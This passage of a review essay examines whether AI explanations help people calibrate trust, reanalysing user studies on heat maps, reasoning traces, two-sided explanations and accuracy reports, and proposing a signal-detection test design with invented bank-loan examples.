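In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied people who don't know what flaw to look for, which makes it harder to find. They trained image models to depend on a cue with no real connection to the answer, such as a hospital's tag pasted onto every X-ray of a young child's hand. Then they asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on the same five-point scale as before. Some participants knew that the model might depend on such cues.

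Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much a prediction depends on a named concept, or the training images that most influenced the prediction. The table shows median ratings.

| | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, flawed model | Warned, sound model | Warned, flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
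| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning, and that only concept scores worked for people with one. That is fair if success means rejecting the flawed model, but the results are slightly better if it means tracking the models' performance. Among people without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's median rating by a point and did not change the sound model's, while people who saw only predictions rated both models the same. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a company from using the model. Influential images made people doubt both models equally, which did not help them tell the two apart.

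Heat maps can also raise false alarms. When the researchers added the hospital tag to images, the maps highlighted the tag even for a model that ignored it, so a reader might reject a sound model. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may be effective, and proposes a single measure for comparing all types on unknown cues.

### Accuracy against faithful explanations

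*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) is the study that varied accuracy most directly. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier, and some saw four words chosen at random. The influential words were highly faithful, since the classifiers nearly always gave the same answer from those words alone.

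The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire, where higher means more trust.

| Accuracy of the classifier | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Trust rose with the classifier's accuracy in every column, and accuracy affected trust more than the type of explanation did. Participants had already judged every tweet themselves, so they could spot a bad classifier by how often it disagreed with them, without needing an explanation.

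To show how well a model performs overall, an explanation would have to widen the perceived gap between good and mediocre models. The gap between the 97% and 76% classifiers was 0.4 without an explanation and 0.1 with the influential words, so faithful explanations made the two seem more alike. That narrowing could be chance, since each of the nine conditions had only about 32 people, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

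When the 97% classifier was wrong and a participant had been right, the participant switched to the wrong answer 6% of the time without an explanation, 17% with random words and 36% with influential words. Influential words therefore increased over-reliance on the best classifier, even though they lowered the trust people reported in it on the questionnaire. Papenmeier and colleagues advise caution about the behavioural figures, which vary a lot. The 97% classifier made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so most participants had only one chance to switch to its wrong answer.

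The classifier with 3% accuracy always gave the opposite answer to the one with 97% accuracy, so the two were equally predictable. A user who did the opposite of its recommendations would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable, so they seem to have treated accuracy and predictability as the same thing.

### A map of a whole dataset

An explanation can also cover a whole dataset at once. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) tested a method called Unsupervised DeepView, which draws every image in a dataset as a dot on a map. Dark areas show where the model is certain, and light areas show where it is unsure or where a small change to an image could easily fool it. The method also shows example images beside the map, which it has labelled certain or uncertain.

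A hundred people saw maps for two models that recognize handwritten digits, and rated each model for trustworthiness, reliability, competence, accuracy and understandability. The model with the darker map averaged 2.91 on a six-point scale where lower is better, and the other averaged 3.51 (p < .001). The researchers conclude that the map helps people calibrate their trust in a model.

However, participants learned that both models had the same accuracy, so their preference was for the model that looked more certain. An overconfident model would also produce a dark map. The two displays also differed in their "uncertain" examples. One model's were badly written digits, which a model could reasonably be uncertain about, and the other's were not. When asked what decided their rating, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the examples.

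The study's standard trust scale doesn't resolve this question either, because Newen and colleagues reworded its items to ask about the explanation ("This explanation is reliable"). It therefore measured trust in the map, not the model. The comparison of the two models relies on the five ratings, a scale made for this study. On the reworded scale, trust was about the same for the map as for plain accuracy figures (p = .933). The paper reports significantly greater distrust of the map, but the p-value of .070 is above the usual .05 threshold.

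All 196 participants also compared two models using plain accuracy figures. One model had accuracies of 99% and 80% on two sets of data, and the other had 95% and 90%. Participants preferred the second by 0.58 points, about the same margin as with the maps. They were meant to infer that the first model had memorised its training data and would do worse on new cases.

### Reporting accuracy and its margin of error

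The direct route is to tell people how often the model has been right. An accuracy figure comes from a limited number of test cases, so it has a margin of error. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen cases, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The census model in the 2020 experiment was 84% accurate. The margin of error for that figure depends on how many cases it is based on.

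| Test cases | Margin for an accuracy of 84% |
|---|---|
| 15 | ± 19 points |
| 100 | ± 7 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2 points |

If a model scores 84% on 100 test cases, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 77% to 91%. Comparing two models takes even more data. If a second model scores 80% on a different 100 cases, the margin of error on the difference is almost 11 points, so the ranking could be wrong. With 1,000 cases each, the margin is about 3.4 points. Testing both models on the same cases usually gives a more precise comparison. These margins don't account for distribution shift, which can make even a precise figure irrelevant.

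The first row of the table shows why people have trouble learning a model's accuracy by using it. If 100 people each try an 84% accurate model on 15 cases, about seven will see no errors and about eight will see five or more. These groups will form quite different opinions of the same model. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier controlled studies, the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the accuracy they were told. Giving more weight to observed accuracy is reasonable if the stated figure comes from data unlike the user's cases, but it is a mistake if the figure comes from 1,000 similar cases and the user has seen only 15.

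### Describing where a model fails

People can't tell from a single accuracy figure which predictions to check. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short statements about the kinds of cases a model does badly on. One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

Their experiment had 225 participants, who judged fake reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. A third of them worked alone, a third had help from an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and a third had the same help along with descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. Each person judged 30 cases, ten of which came from two groups where the AI did much worse than usual. The descriptions appeared only with those ten.

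Descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate, both because people corrected the AI's errors in the groups with a warning and because they relied on the AI more in cases without one. The second effect is unusual because a warning about one kind of case reassured people about the rest. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire.

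The descriptions did not always help. They add little when the errors are already obvious, and they cannot help someone who knows the AI is wrong but doesn't know the right answer. Weak groups also made up a third of the cases, and descriptions will prevent fewer errors where such cases are rare.

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be few, short and useful for deciding what to do, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time. They also explain that a developer might describe a weakness instead of fixing it because fixes often need data that are expensive to collect, and retraining can cause new errors elsewhere.

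Developers can find weak groups by searching with software or from users' reports. An earlier method by Mozannar and colleagues finds regions of similar cases around a model's errors and teaches users with examples from them. In any such search, sampling error can make a group look weak when it isn't. Suppose a bank divides its test data into 40 groups of 50 applicants, and the model's true accuracy is 84% in every group. About one group will score below 74% by chance, and a warning about it would make loan officers distrust predictions that are as reliable as the rest. The bank should confirm a weakness on new cases before warning anyone about it.

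### Disclosing limitations

Ventura and colleagues tested whether a general introduction to a model's limitations improves trust calibration. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment consisted of a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well the image matched the training data, and a heat map.

Each participant received one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had two confident predictions, the third had two unconfident ones, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and added that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's output a great deal. For every lesion, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy, using a scale from 0 to 100 for all three.

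People who read about the limitation reported an average trust of 73, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples, and their estimates of accuracy were also about six points higher. Learning about a weakness may reassure people that the developer is honest, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The limitation group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same mix of examples without reading about the limitation, so the examples may have caused much of the increase. The introductions made no significant difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire at the end, once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were beforehand.

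Each participant saw one of five packages of cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers the packages explained, and how much more the introductions explained. To measure calibration, the researchers calculated the distance between each person's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the AI's accuracy on the cases that person saw.

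| | Packages of cases | Added by introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy estimates | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Distance of trust from the benchmarks | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Distance of accuracy estimates from the benchmarks | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The large figures in the lower rows could arise even if nobody noticed how good the predictions in their package were, because most of the benchmarks come from the packages. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time in one package and 70% in another, and every participant answers 70 to every question. The distance from the benchmark is 10 for everyone with the weaker package and zero for everyone with the better one, so the packages explain all of the variation. Ventura and colleagues nevertheless take the large figures as a sign that people noticed the quality of the predictions. The upper rows are a fairer comparison, and there the cases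 mattered only slightly more than the introductions.

The study found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, but the researchers could not test this properly because they could not fit reliable models of calibration over time. Improvement would have been surprising anyway, because the participants never learned which lesions were melanomas. They saw only the AI's scores and heat maps, so they could not learn how often it was right.

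### Whether a performance report is an explanation

Most of the evidence that people can tell good models from bad ones involves accuracy figures, visible errors and descriptions of weaknesses. Whether these count as explanations depends on the definition. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to designing explanations for people without technical training, distinguishes a narrow definition, which covers only information about how a model reaches its decisions, from a broad one that also includes background such as the training data and the model's performance. It adopts the broad definition and lists performance as one of twelve forms of explanation, under "supplementary information". Cabrera and colleagues reserve the term for accounts of why a model produced an output, which excludes their own descriptions of what a model tends to produce.

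The stricter view is more useful here because a performance report and a claim about the model's reasoning need different tests. If a bank called both of them explanations, a loan officer might take the model's good track record as evidence that its reasons are sound.

A description of a model's weaknesses can become an explanation if it includes a cause. For example, a developer might report that a model is often wrong about seasonal workers because its training data contained only 40 of them. Without the cause, this would only be a performance report. With it, the report also explains the errors, provided that the developer has checked the cause, for instance by adding more seasonal workers to the training data and seeing whether the errors become rarer.

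## Testing whether users' trust follows reliability

An explanation can contain a good estimate of reliability and still not change readers' decisions. To find out whether its explanation works, the bank has to test it on loan officers and check whether it leads them to accept more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones.

### A test in five steps

1. Choose cases at every level of confidence, with enough confident errors to analyse.
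2. Assign readers at random to four groups. All of them see the predictions. The first group sees nothing else, the second also sees the confidence score, the third sees the explanation, and the fourth sees an explanation that belongs to another case.
3. For every case, record whether the reader accepts the prediction and how likely they think it is to be right.
4. Compare the groups separately on right and wrong predictions.
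5. Repeat the test with inputs unlike the model's training data.

Sampling equally from confidence bands, as in the 2020 experiment, yields few confident errors, because a calibrated model is wrong in only one of 20 predictions made with 0.95 confidence. The bank can instead include equal numbers of four kinds of case, as in the invented example below. The second column shows how common each kind is in ordinary use.

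| Kind of case | Per 1,000 predictions | Accepted with confidence score | Accepted with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 570 | 90% | 90% |
| Confident and wrong | 30 | 90% | 50% |
| Doubtful and right | 260 | 50% | 60% |
| Doubtful and wrong | 140 | 50% | 30% |
| **AUC, all kinds weighted equally** | | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| **AUC, weighted by ordinary frequency** | | 0.60 | 0.74 |

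Including equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions at each confidence level makes the confidence score look useless, because half the predictions are wrong whatever the score. Weighting the results by how often each kind of prediction ordinarily occurs makes the comparison fair again, but it can't correct for readers who notice that the model is wrong half the time and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

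The prediction-only group shows how many errors readers spot unaided. The confidence group shows whether the explanation does better than a number that is much easier to produce. This comparison is demanding because, in *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence brought people's reliance closer to the AI's correctness than showing detailed reasoning did. If the bank plans to show the score and the explanation together, it needs a fifth group that sees both.

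The borrowed explanations in the fourth group test whether readers respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. If borrowed explanations have the same effect as real ones, readers are responding only to presence. Borrowed explanations should match the real ones in length, since longer explanations raise confidence by themselves. They should also come from cases with the same prediction and similar confidence, or readers may notice the mismatch. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested the effect of mismatched explanations, though on 14 AI models judging answers to questions rather than on human readers. Plausible explanations made the models reject fewer answers, both right and wrong. Explanations that did not fit the question made all 14 more inclined to reject, and the models rejected right answers about 31 percentage points more often.

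Asking for a probability in each case, as the skin-lesion study did, can reveal doubts too small to change a reader's decision. For the decisions themselves, signal detection theory provides two measures:

d′ = z(share of right predictions accepted) − z(share of wrong predictions accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right predictions accepted) + z(share of wrong predictions accepted)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′, is how well the reader can tell right predictions from wrong ones. The second, the criterion c, is the reader's general tendency to accept or reject predictions, and it is negative when they tend to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking with the same two quantities, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion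 that is too lenient for the stakes.

Unlike the AUC from earlier sections, d′ accounts for readers who accept nearly everything, but it assumes that their impressions of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width. It is also infinite for a reader who accepts every right prediction or rejects every wrong one. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5.

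For the last step, the bank could mix applicants from the resort town with familiar ones. Without the familiar cases, a reader who distrusted everything would get a perfect score.

### Why average ratings cannot answer the question

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and two groups of readers rate their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100. The first group rates every prediction 70. The second rates right predictions 79 on average and wrong ones 49. Both groups average 70, so a researcher who compares only the averages would miss that only the second group can tell right predictions from wrong ones. A single trust rating at the end of a study has the same problem, and the researcher can't split it afterwards into ratings for right and wrong predictions.

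Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to reliability. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed 200 people how a classifier labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its answers to new sentences and to rate how predictable it was. Heat maps led to higher ratings than bar charts of the same information, but people's predictions were no more accurate. Random noise in the classifier made people's predictions worse without lowering their ratings. After the researchers controlled for the other measures, people who trusted the system more predicted its answers less accurately.

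In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another 200 people learned to predict a simulated AI's outputs from highlighted charts. Their ratings were related to how accurately they predicted the outputs only when the highlights were completely correct. The ratings were therefore least informative for faulty explanations, which are the most important ones to catch in a test.

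### One-sided explanations, two-sided explanations and reasoning traces

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several explanations on high-school graduates. The participants judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

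One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw a different text: the model's reasoning trace (the reasoning it wrote before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with reasons for and against it. The paper reports 25 people per group, but its published counts fit 24 in two of the groups. The acceptance rates and accuracies below come from the published counts, and d′ and c come from the formulas above.

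| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read full traces judged the answers as accurately as people who read two-sided explanations, and the paper's statistical model shows no difference between the two groups (p = .93). This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided and summary groups both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper says only the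 two-sided group did.

Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about four, so they did not make people accept answers indiscriminately either.

Readers of two-sided explanations stood out as cautious, accepting seven fewer of every 100 right answers, and seven fewer of every 100 wrong ones, than readers of full traces did. Two-sided explanations are better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Even this difference could be due to chance, though (p = .07 for right answers and .14 for wrong ones).

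The evidence that two-sided explanations help at all is also weak. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, two-sided explanations led to more accurate judgements than the answer alone (p = .032), and one-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than two-sided ones did (p = .017). But a direct comparison of accuracy gives a gain of 7.3 points with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, and the interval for wrong answers also includes zero. The model's interval for accuracy is about a quarter narrower than 384 yes-or-no judgements would normally allow, and the paper doesn't explain why. The analysis also includes four comparisons for each outcome, and neither p-value is below the .0125 that a standard correction for this would require.

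Larger studies could settle the question. Even if every judgement is independent, a study needs about 750 judgements of right answers and 750 of wrong ones in each group. This would give it an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point increase in the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Each group would need nearly 190 people judging eight cases each, or about 47 judging 32 each. Palod and colleagues had about 100 judgements of each kind per group.

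Participants' opinions of the explanations did not match how well they judged the answers. They thought the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for full traces. Participants who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and those who did not accepted it 36% of the time. The published percentages imply that participants found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. Whether they found the trace helpful therefore strongly influenced whether they accepted the answer, but it was only a weak guide to whether the answer was correct.

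The two-sided explanations contained no estimate of reliability. Another model, DeepSeek V3, was asked to write up to 250 words for and up to 250 words against every answer. Since every answer came with arguments against it, readers could not identify the wrong answers just by seeing that there were objections. The explanations could help only if the arguments were more convincing on the correct side. In the published example, the answer is right, and the arguments against it are mostly possible calculation mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. Arguments like these could make a reader more cautious about any answer.

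### Borrowed explanations and unfamiliar inputs

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used both borrowed explanations and unfamiliar inputs, but with language models as judges instead of people. A forecasting model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the Shapley values for each forecast into a short written explanation, and also served as the judges. Such explanations had scored highly for clarity and plausibility in earlier work.

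In one experiment, the judges estimated the size of the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the input data, the Shapley values and the model's past accuracy.

| | Correct range chosen | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No written explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

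Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Real explanations raised confidence (p = .002), and borrowed ones raised it about two thirds as much, just short of significance (p = .051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. This is plausible, but the lack of a significant difference between real and borrowed explanations (p = .12) does not show that they were equivalent. Both effects on confidence were small, at most 0.14 points.

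The results were more worrying when the inputs were unfamiliar. The researchers lowered the recorded electricity use in cold seasons, raised it in warm ones, and ran the forecasting model again. The judges had to decide whether each forecast was reliable.

| | Ordinary forecasts judged unreliable | Altered forecasts judged unreliable | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written explanation | 5.0% | 30.0% | 1.12 |
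| With written explanation | 1.7% | 15.0% | 1.09 |

Detection of the unreliable forecasts fell from 30% to 15%. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the altered numbers but did not mention that the numbers made no sense for the season, which made a bad forecast look well reasoned.

The d′ values, calculated here from the published rates, suggest that the explanations hardly changed the judges' ability to separate ordinary forecasts from altered ones, but made them less willing to call any forecast unreliable. This slightly improved their results on ordinary forecasts and made them much worse on altered ones. A test on ordinary inputs alone would have made the explanations look harmless or even helpful.

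These results may not apply to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be more susceptible to fluent text, but they tested no people. People who know the household might notice an impossible winter reading sooner than a language model did. The study covers only one household, one forecasting method and one way of altering the inputs.

### What the failures look like in data

The invented results below show how the test would distinguish a successful explanation from four kinds of failure.

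| Result | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only, for comparison | 70% | 50% | |
| Successful tracking | 75% | 30% | Borrowed explanations remove the benefit |
| Uniform rise in acceptance | 80% | 60% | Borrowed explanations may have the same effect |
| Ignored cue | 70% | 50% | Acceptance is the same after strong and weak warnings |
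| Misread cue | 60% | 60% | Acceptance follows the cue, but not correctness |
| Reassurance on unfamiliar inputs | 75% | 30% on familiar inputs, 65% on unfamiliar ones | The failure is invisible without the last step |

A uniform rise in reliance is easy to mistake for success, because overall accuracy may stay the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) reports a nearly uniform rise in a study of 320 people. Participants used GPT-4o's predictions to help them predict either people's incomes or whether students would pass a course. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

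People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone (p = .03), but their accuracy did not differ significantly across the four conditions (p = .44). Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, but they had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs confirmation. The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A developer can therefore cause over-reliance without trying to persuade anyone.

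Reliance can also fall overall. In *To Err Is AI!*, Gaole He (2024) expected an exercise in finding an AI's faults to make people rely on it more appropriately. They relied on it less instead, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on. In a study that counted only how often people accepted wrong advice, such a general drop in reliance could look like better calibration.

People can like an explanation and look at it without letting it affect their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations of the AI's advice and spent time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye-tracking or the participants' comments alone would have suggested that the design worked.

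Ignoring a cue is sensible if the cue is uninformative. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems before giving a final answer. Teams that revised their answers cited the confidence scores only about 2% of the time, and these decisions were right only about half the time. Confidence scores were not comparable across systems, so a wrong answer from one could have a score of 93% while a right answer from another had 87%. The bank should check that its cue predicts errors before blaming loan officers for ignoring it.

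The same study shows how people can misread explanations. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team would choose its answer. The best predictors of correctness included how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). The teams' choices depended more on what the paper calls surface signals, such as quotations (70%) and an automatic measure of similarity in meaning (66%). Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the top six predictors of both correctness and the teams' choices.

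These figures need some caution, partly because always predicting that a randomly picked AI answer was right would be correct 59% of the time. A language model scored the explanations for understanding and coherence, and its scores may partly reflect its own ability to identify right answers. The study was observational, so it cannot show that quotations caused the teams to choose an answer. An experiment could test this by adding a quotation to half of the explanations, chosen without regard to whether the answers are right, and measuring whether teams accept those answers more often.

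### Arguments against the prediction

Two-sided explanations would be more informative if the opposing argument came from a source that really disagreed. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) get that argument from a second model that makes a different prediction. They tested this on 178 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a model that was wrong about eight of the 20. One group saw only the model's prediction, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw the same supporting words plus a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that. A fourth saw words for and against, all taken from the first model.

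People who saw a dissenting model accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who saw a single explanation (p < .001) or words for and against from one model (p = .009), but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The group that saw the dissenting model also reported the least trust in the predictions, so this design would have ranked last if success had been measured by trust ratings.

Reingold and colleagues argue that if people had merely become more sceptical of right predictions, their accuracy would have fallen. But suppose dissent lowered acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike by 15 points. With 12 right and eight wrong predictions, accuracy would fall by only

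(12 × 0.15 − 8 × 0.15) / 20 = 0.03

or three points, which groups of about 45 people could easily miss. The published results therefore fit a general rise in caution as well as better discrimination, and only separate figures for right predictions could distinguish the two.

Dissent could help people more in ordinary use than it did in this experiment. Every review in the study had a dissenting model, so people could not use the presence of dissent to tell which predictions were wrong. The two models disagreed on only about 10% of all the test reviews. If a system showed dissent only in those cases, seeing it would warn people of a possible error, provided that the first model is wrong more often when the second disagrees. The method will still miss errors that both models make.

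Offering users an alternative answer may not be enough to help them when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions that an AI answered with low confidence, 76 of them incorrectly. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate when its first choice was right, but produced no meaningful gain when its first choice was wrong.

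*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against a prediction only when the user's trust is high. The hypothesis is that this will reduce over-reliance without an equal increase in rejections of correct predictions. But when high trust is justified, reasons against the prediction could do harm. It would be better to show them only when trust is high and estimated reliability is low.

### A separate warning shown first

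Lukassen and colleagues suggest separating the warning from the explanation. A simple check would compare the input with the training data, and readers would see a warning about any unusual values before they read a fluent written explanation of the forecast.

The researchers have not tested this design. The check would have to compare past electricity use with the season, because an unusually low reading for January might be normal for July. A rule that looks at each number separately could therefore miss the altered records in their own experiment. A bank would likewise need to look for unusual combinations of features.

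False alarms are another problem. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 applicants are unlike the training data, and the check flags 80% of them along with 10% of the others. It will issue 40 justified warnings and 95 unjustified ones, so about 70% of its warnings will be false alarms. Loan officers may soon ignore all the warnings. The bank also needs past outcomes to find out which warnings predict errors, as it would with any measure of distance from the training data.

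The bank can test the design by adding two groups to the experiment, one that sees the warning before the explanation and one that sees it as the explanation's last sentence. If the order matters, the first group will accept fewer wrong predictions about unfamiliar applicants than the second, and just as many right predictions about everyone else.

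## When calibrated trust leads to better decisions

A loan officer can know exactly how reliable each prediction is and still make no better decisions. Doubting a prediction improves the outcome only if the officer has a better option than following it.

### Two groups of applicants

Suppose the bank's applicants fall into two equal groups, and a perfect explanation shows the officer which group each applicant belongs to. The table gives the share of cases that the model and two officers each get right on their own.

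| | First group | Second group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Officer A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Officer B | 80% | 70% | 75% |

Officer A does best by following the model every time, which gives 75% accuracy. If A decides the second group alone because the model's reliability is low there, accuracy falls to 72.5%. Officer B should follow the model in the first group and decide the second alone, which gives 82.5%.

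Officer A could still gain by choosing case by case between their own answer and the model's, depending on how much their errors overlap. If their errors in the second group are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of cases, so always choosing the better answer would give 77.5% accuracy. If A is wrong whenever the model is, accuracy can't exceed the model's own 55%. Better-calibrated trust left accuracy unchanged in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and on Steyvers and colleagues' exam questions, probably also because people lacked a better answer than the model's.

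### The value of a signal

Knowing that a prediction is doubtful may help someone make a better decision even if they can't make a better prediction. Suppose the model predicts repayment for everyone in both groups, a repaid loan earns £1,000 and a default costs £5,000. The average loan earns £700 in the first group and loses £1,700 in the second. An officer who can't tell the groups apart would lose an average of £500 per loan by lending to everyone, so does best by lending to nobody. An officer who can tell them apart lends only to the first group and earns an average of £350 per applicant. But if each refusal counts as a prediction of default, this officer is right only 70% of the time, less often than the model.

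The £350 is the value of the signal in decision theory:

value = E[ highest expected payoff given the signal ] − highest expected payoff without it

The outer E averages over everything the signal might show. A signal that never changes the best action has no value.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this measure to explanations. They calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from all the information about a case, and how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided. They then compare both figures with the improvement the explanation produces in an experiment. An explanation computed from the case and the prediction contains no new information, so it can help people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise have missed. A bank can run a pilot without explanations to estimate how much people miss, and drop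 the project if they miss very little.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's deception study, in which unaided people captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by ten percentage points, but highlighting random words also raised it by seven (95% interval three to ten). Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

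### Explanations for people who can correct the AI

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a weakness in earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations. In every study they tabulated, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one version of the deception task, people with the AI were right 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone.

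They therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, which participants classified as positive or negative, and 20 questions from law-school admission tests. Each condition had about 100 participants. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw reasons for that answer, and others saw reasons for the AI's two most likely answers. An adaptive version added the reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. This was an early attempt at an explanation that tracks reliability.

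On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw reasons for the answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations to the confidence score did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a researcher wrote the explanations by hand. On the beer reviews and the law questions, seeing reasons for the AI's answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

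The adaptive version made people agree less with low-confidence answers but did not improve their accuracy. On each set of reviews, the AI was right in 24 of the 25 high-confidence cases (96%) and 18 of the 25 others (72%). Doubting it on the second 25 improves accuracy only for someone who can classify more than 18 of them correctly, and Bansal and colleagues were unsure whether the extra reasons helped people do that. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues found that, with one exception, the explanations for the reviews contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, which may be why they failed.

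### Pointing to what the person is missing

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations around information that the AI uses but people overlook. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built and tested such an explanation in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Their explanation uses Shapley values to highlight the features that contribute most to the value the prediction adds beyond the information in people's own guesses.

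In the experiment, 421 people each priced 12 houses on their own and then revised their prices with a model's help. The researchers disguised two useful facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that only the model could use them. The model's prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. The reduction was 5.88 points when an ordinary Shapley chart was added, and 6.94 points when the chart also had highlights.

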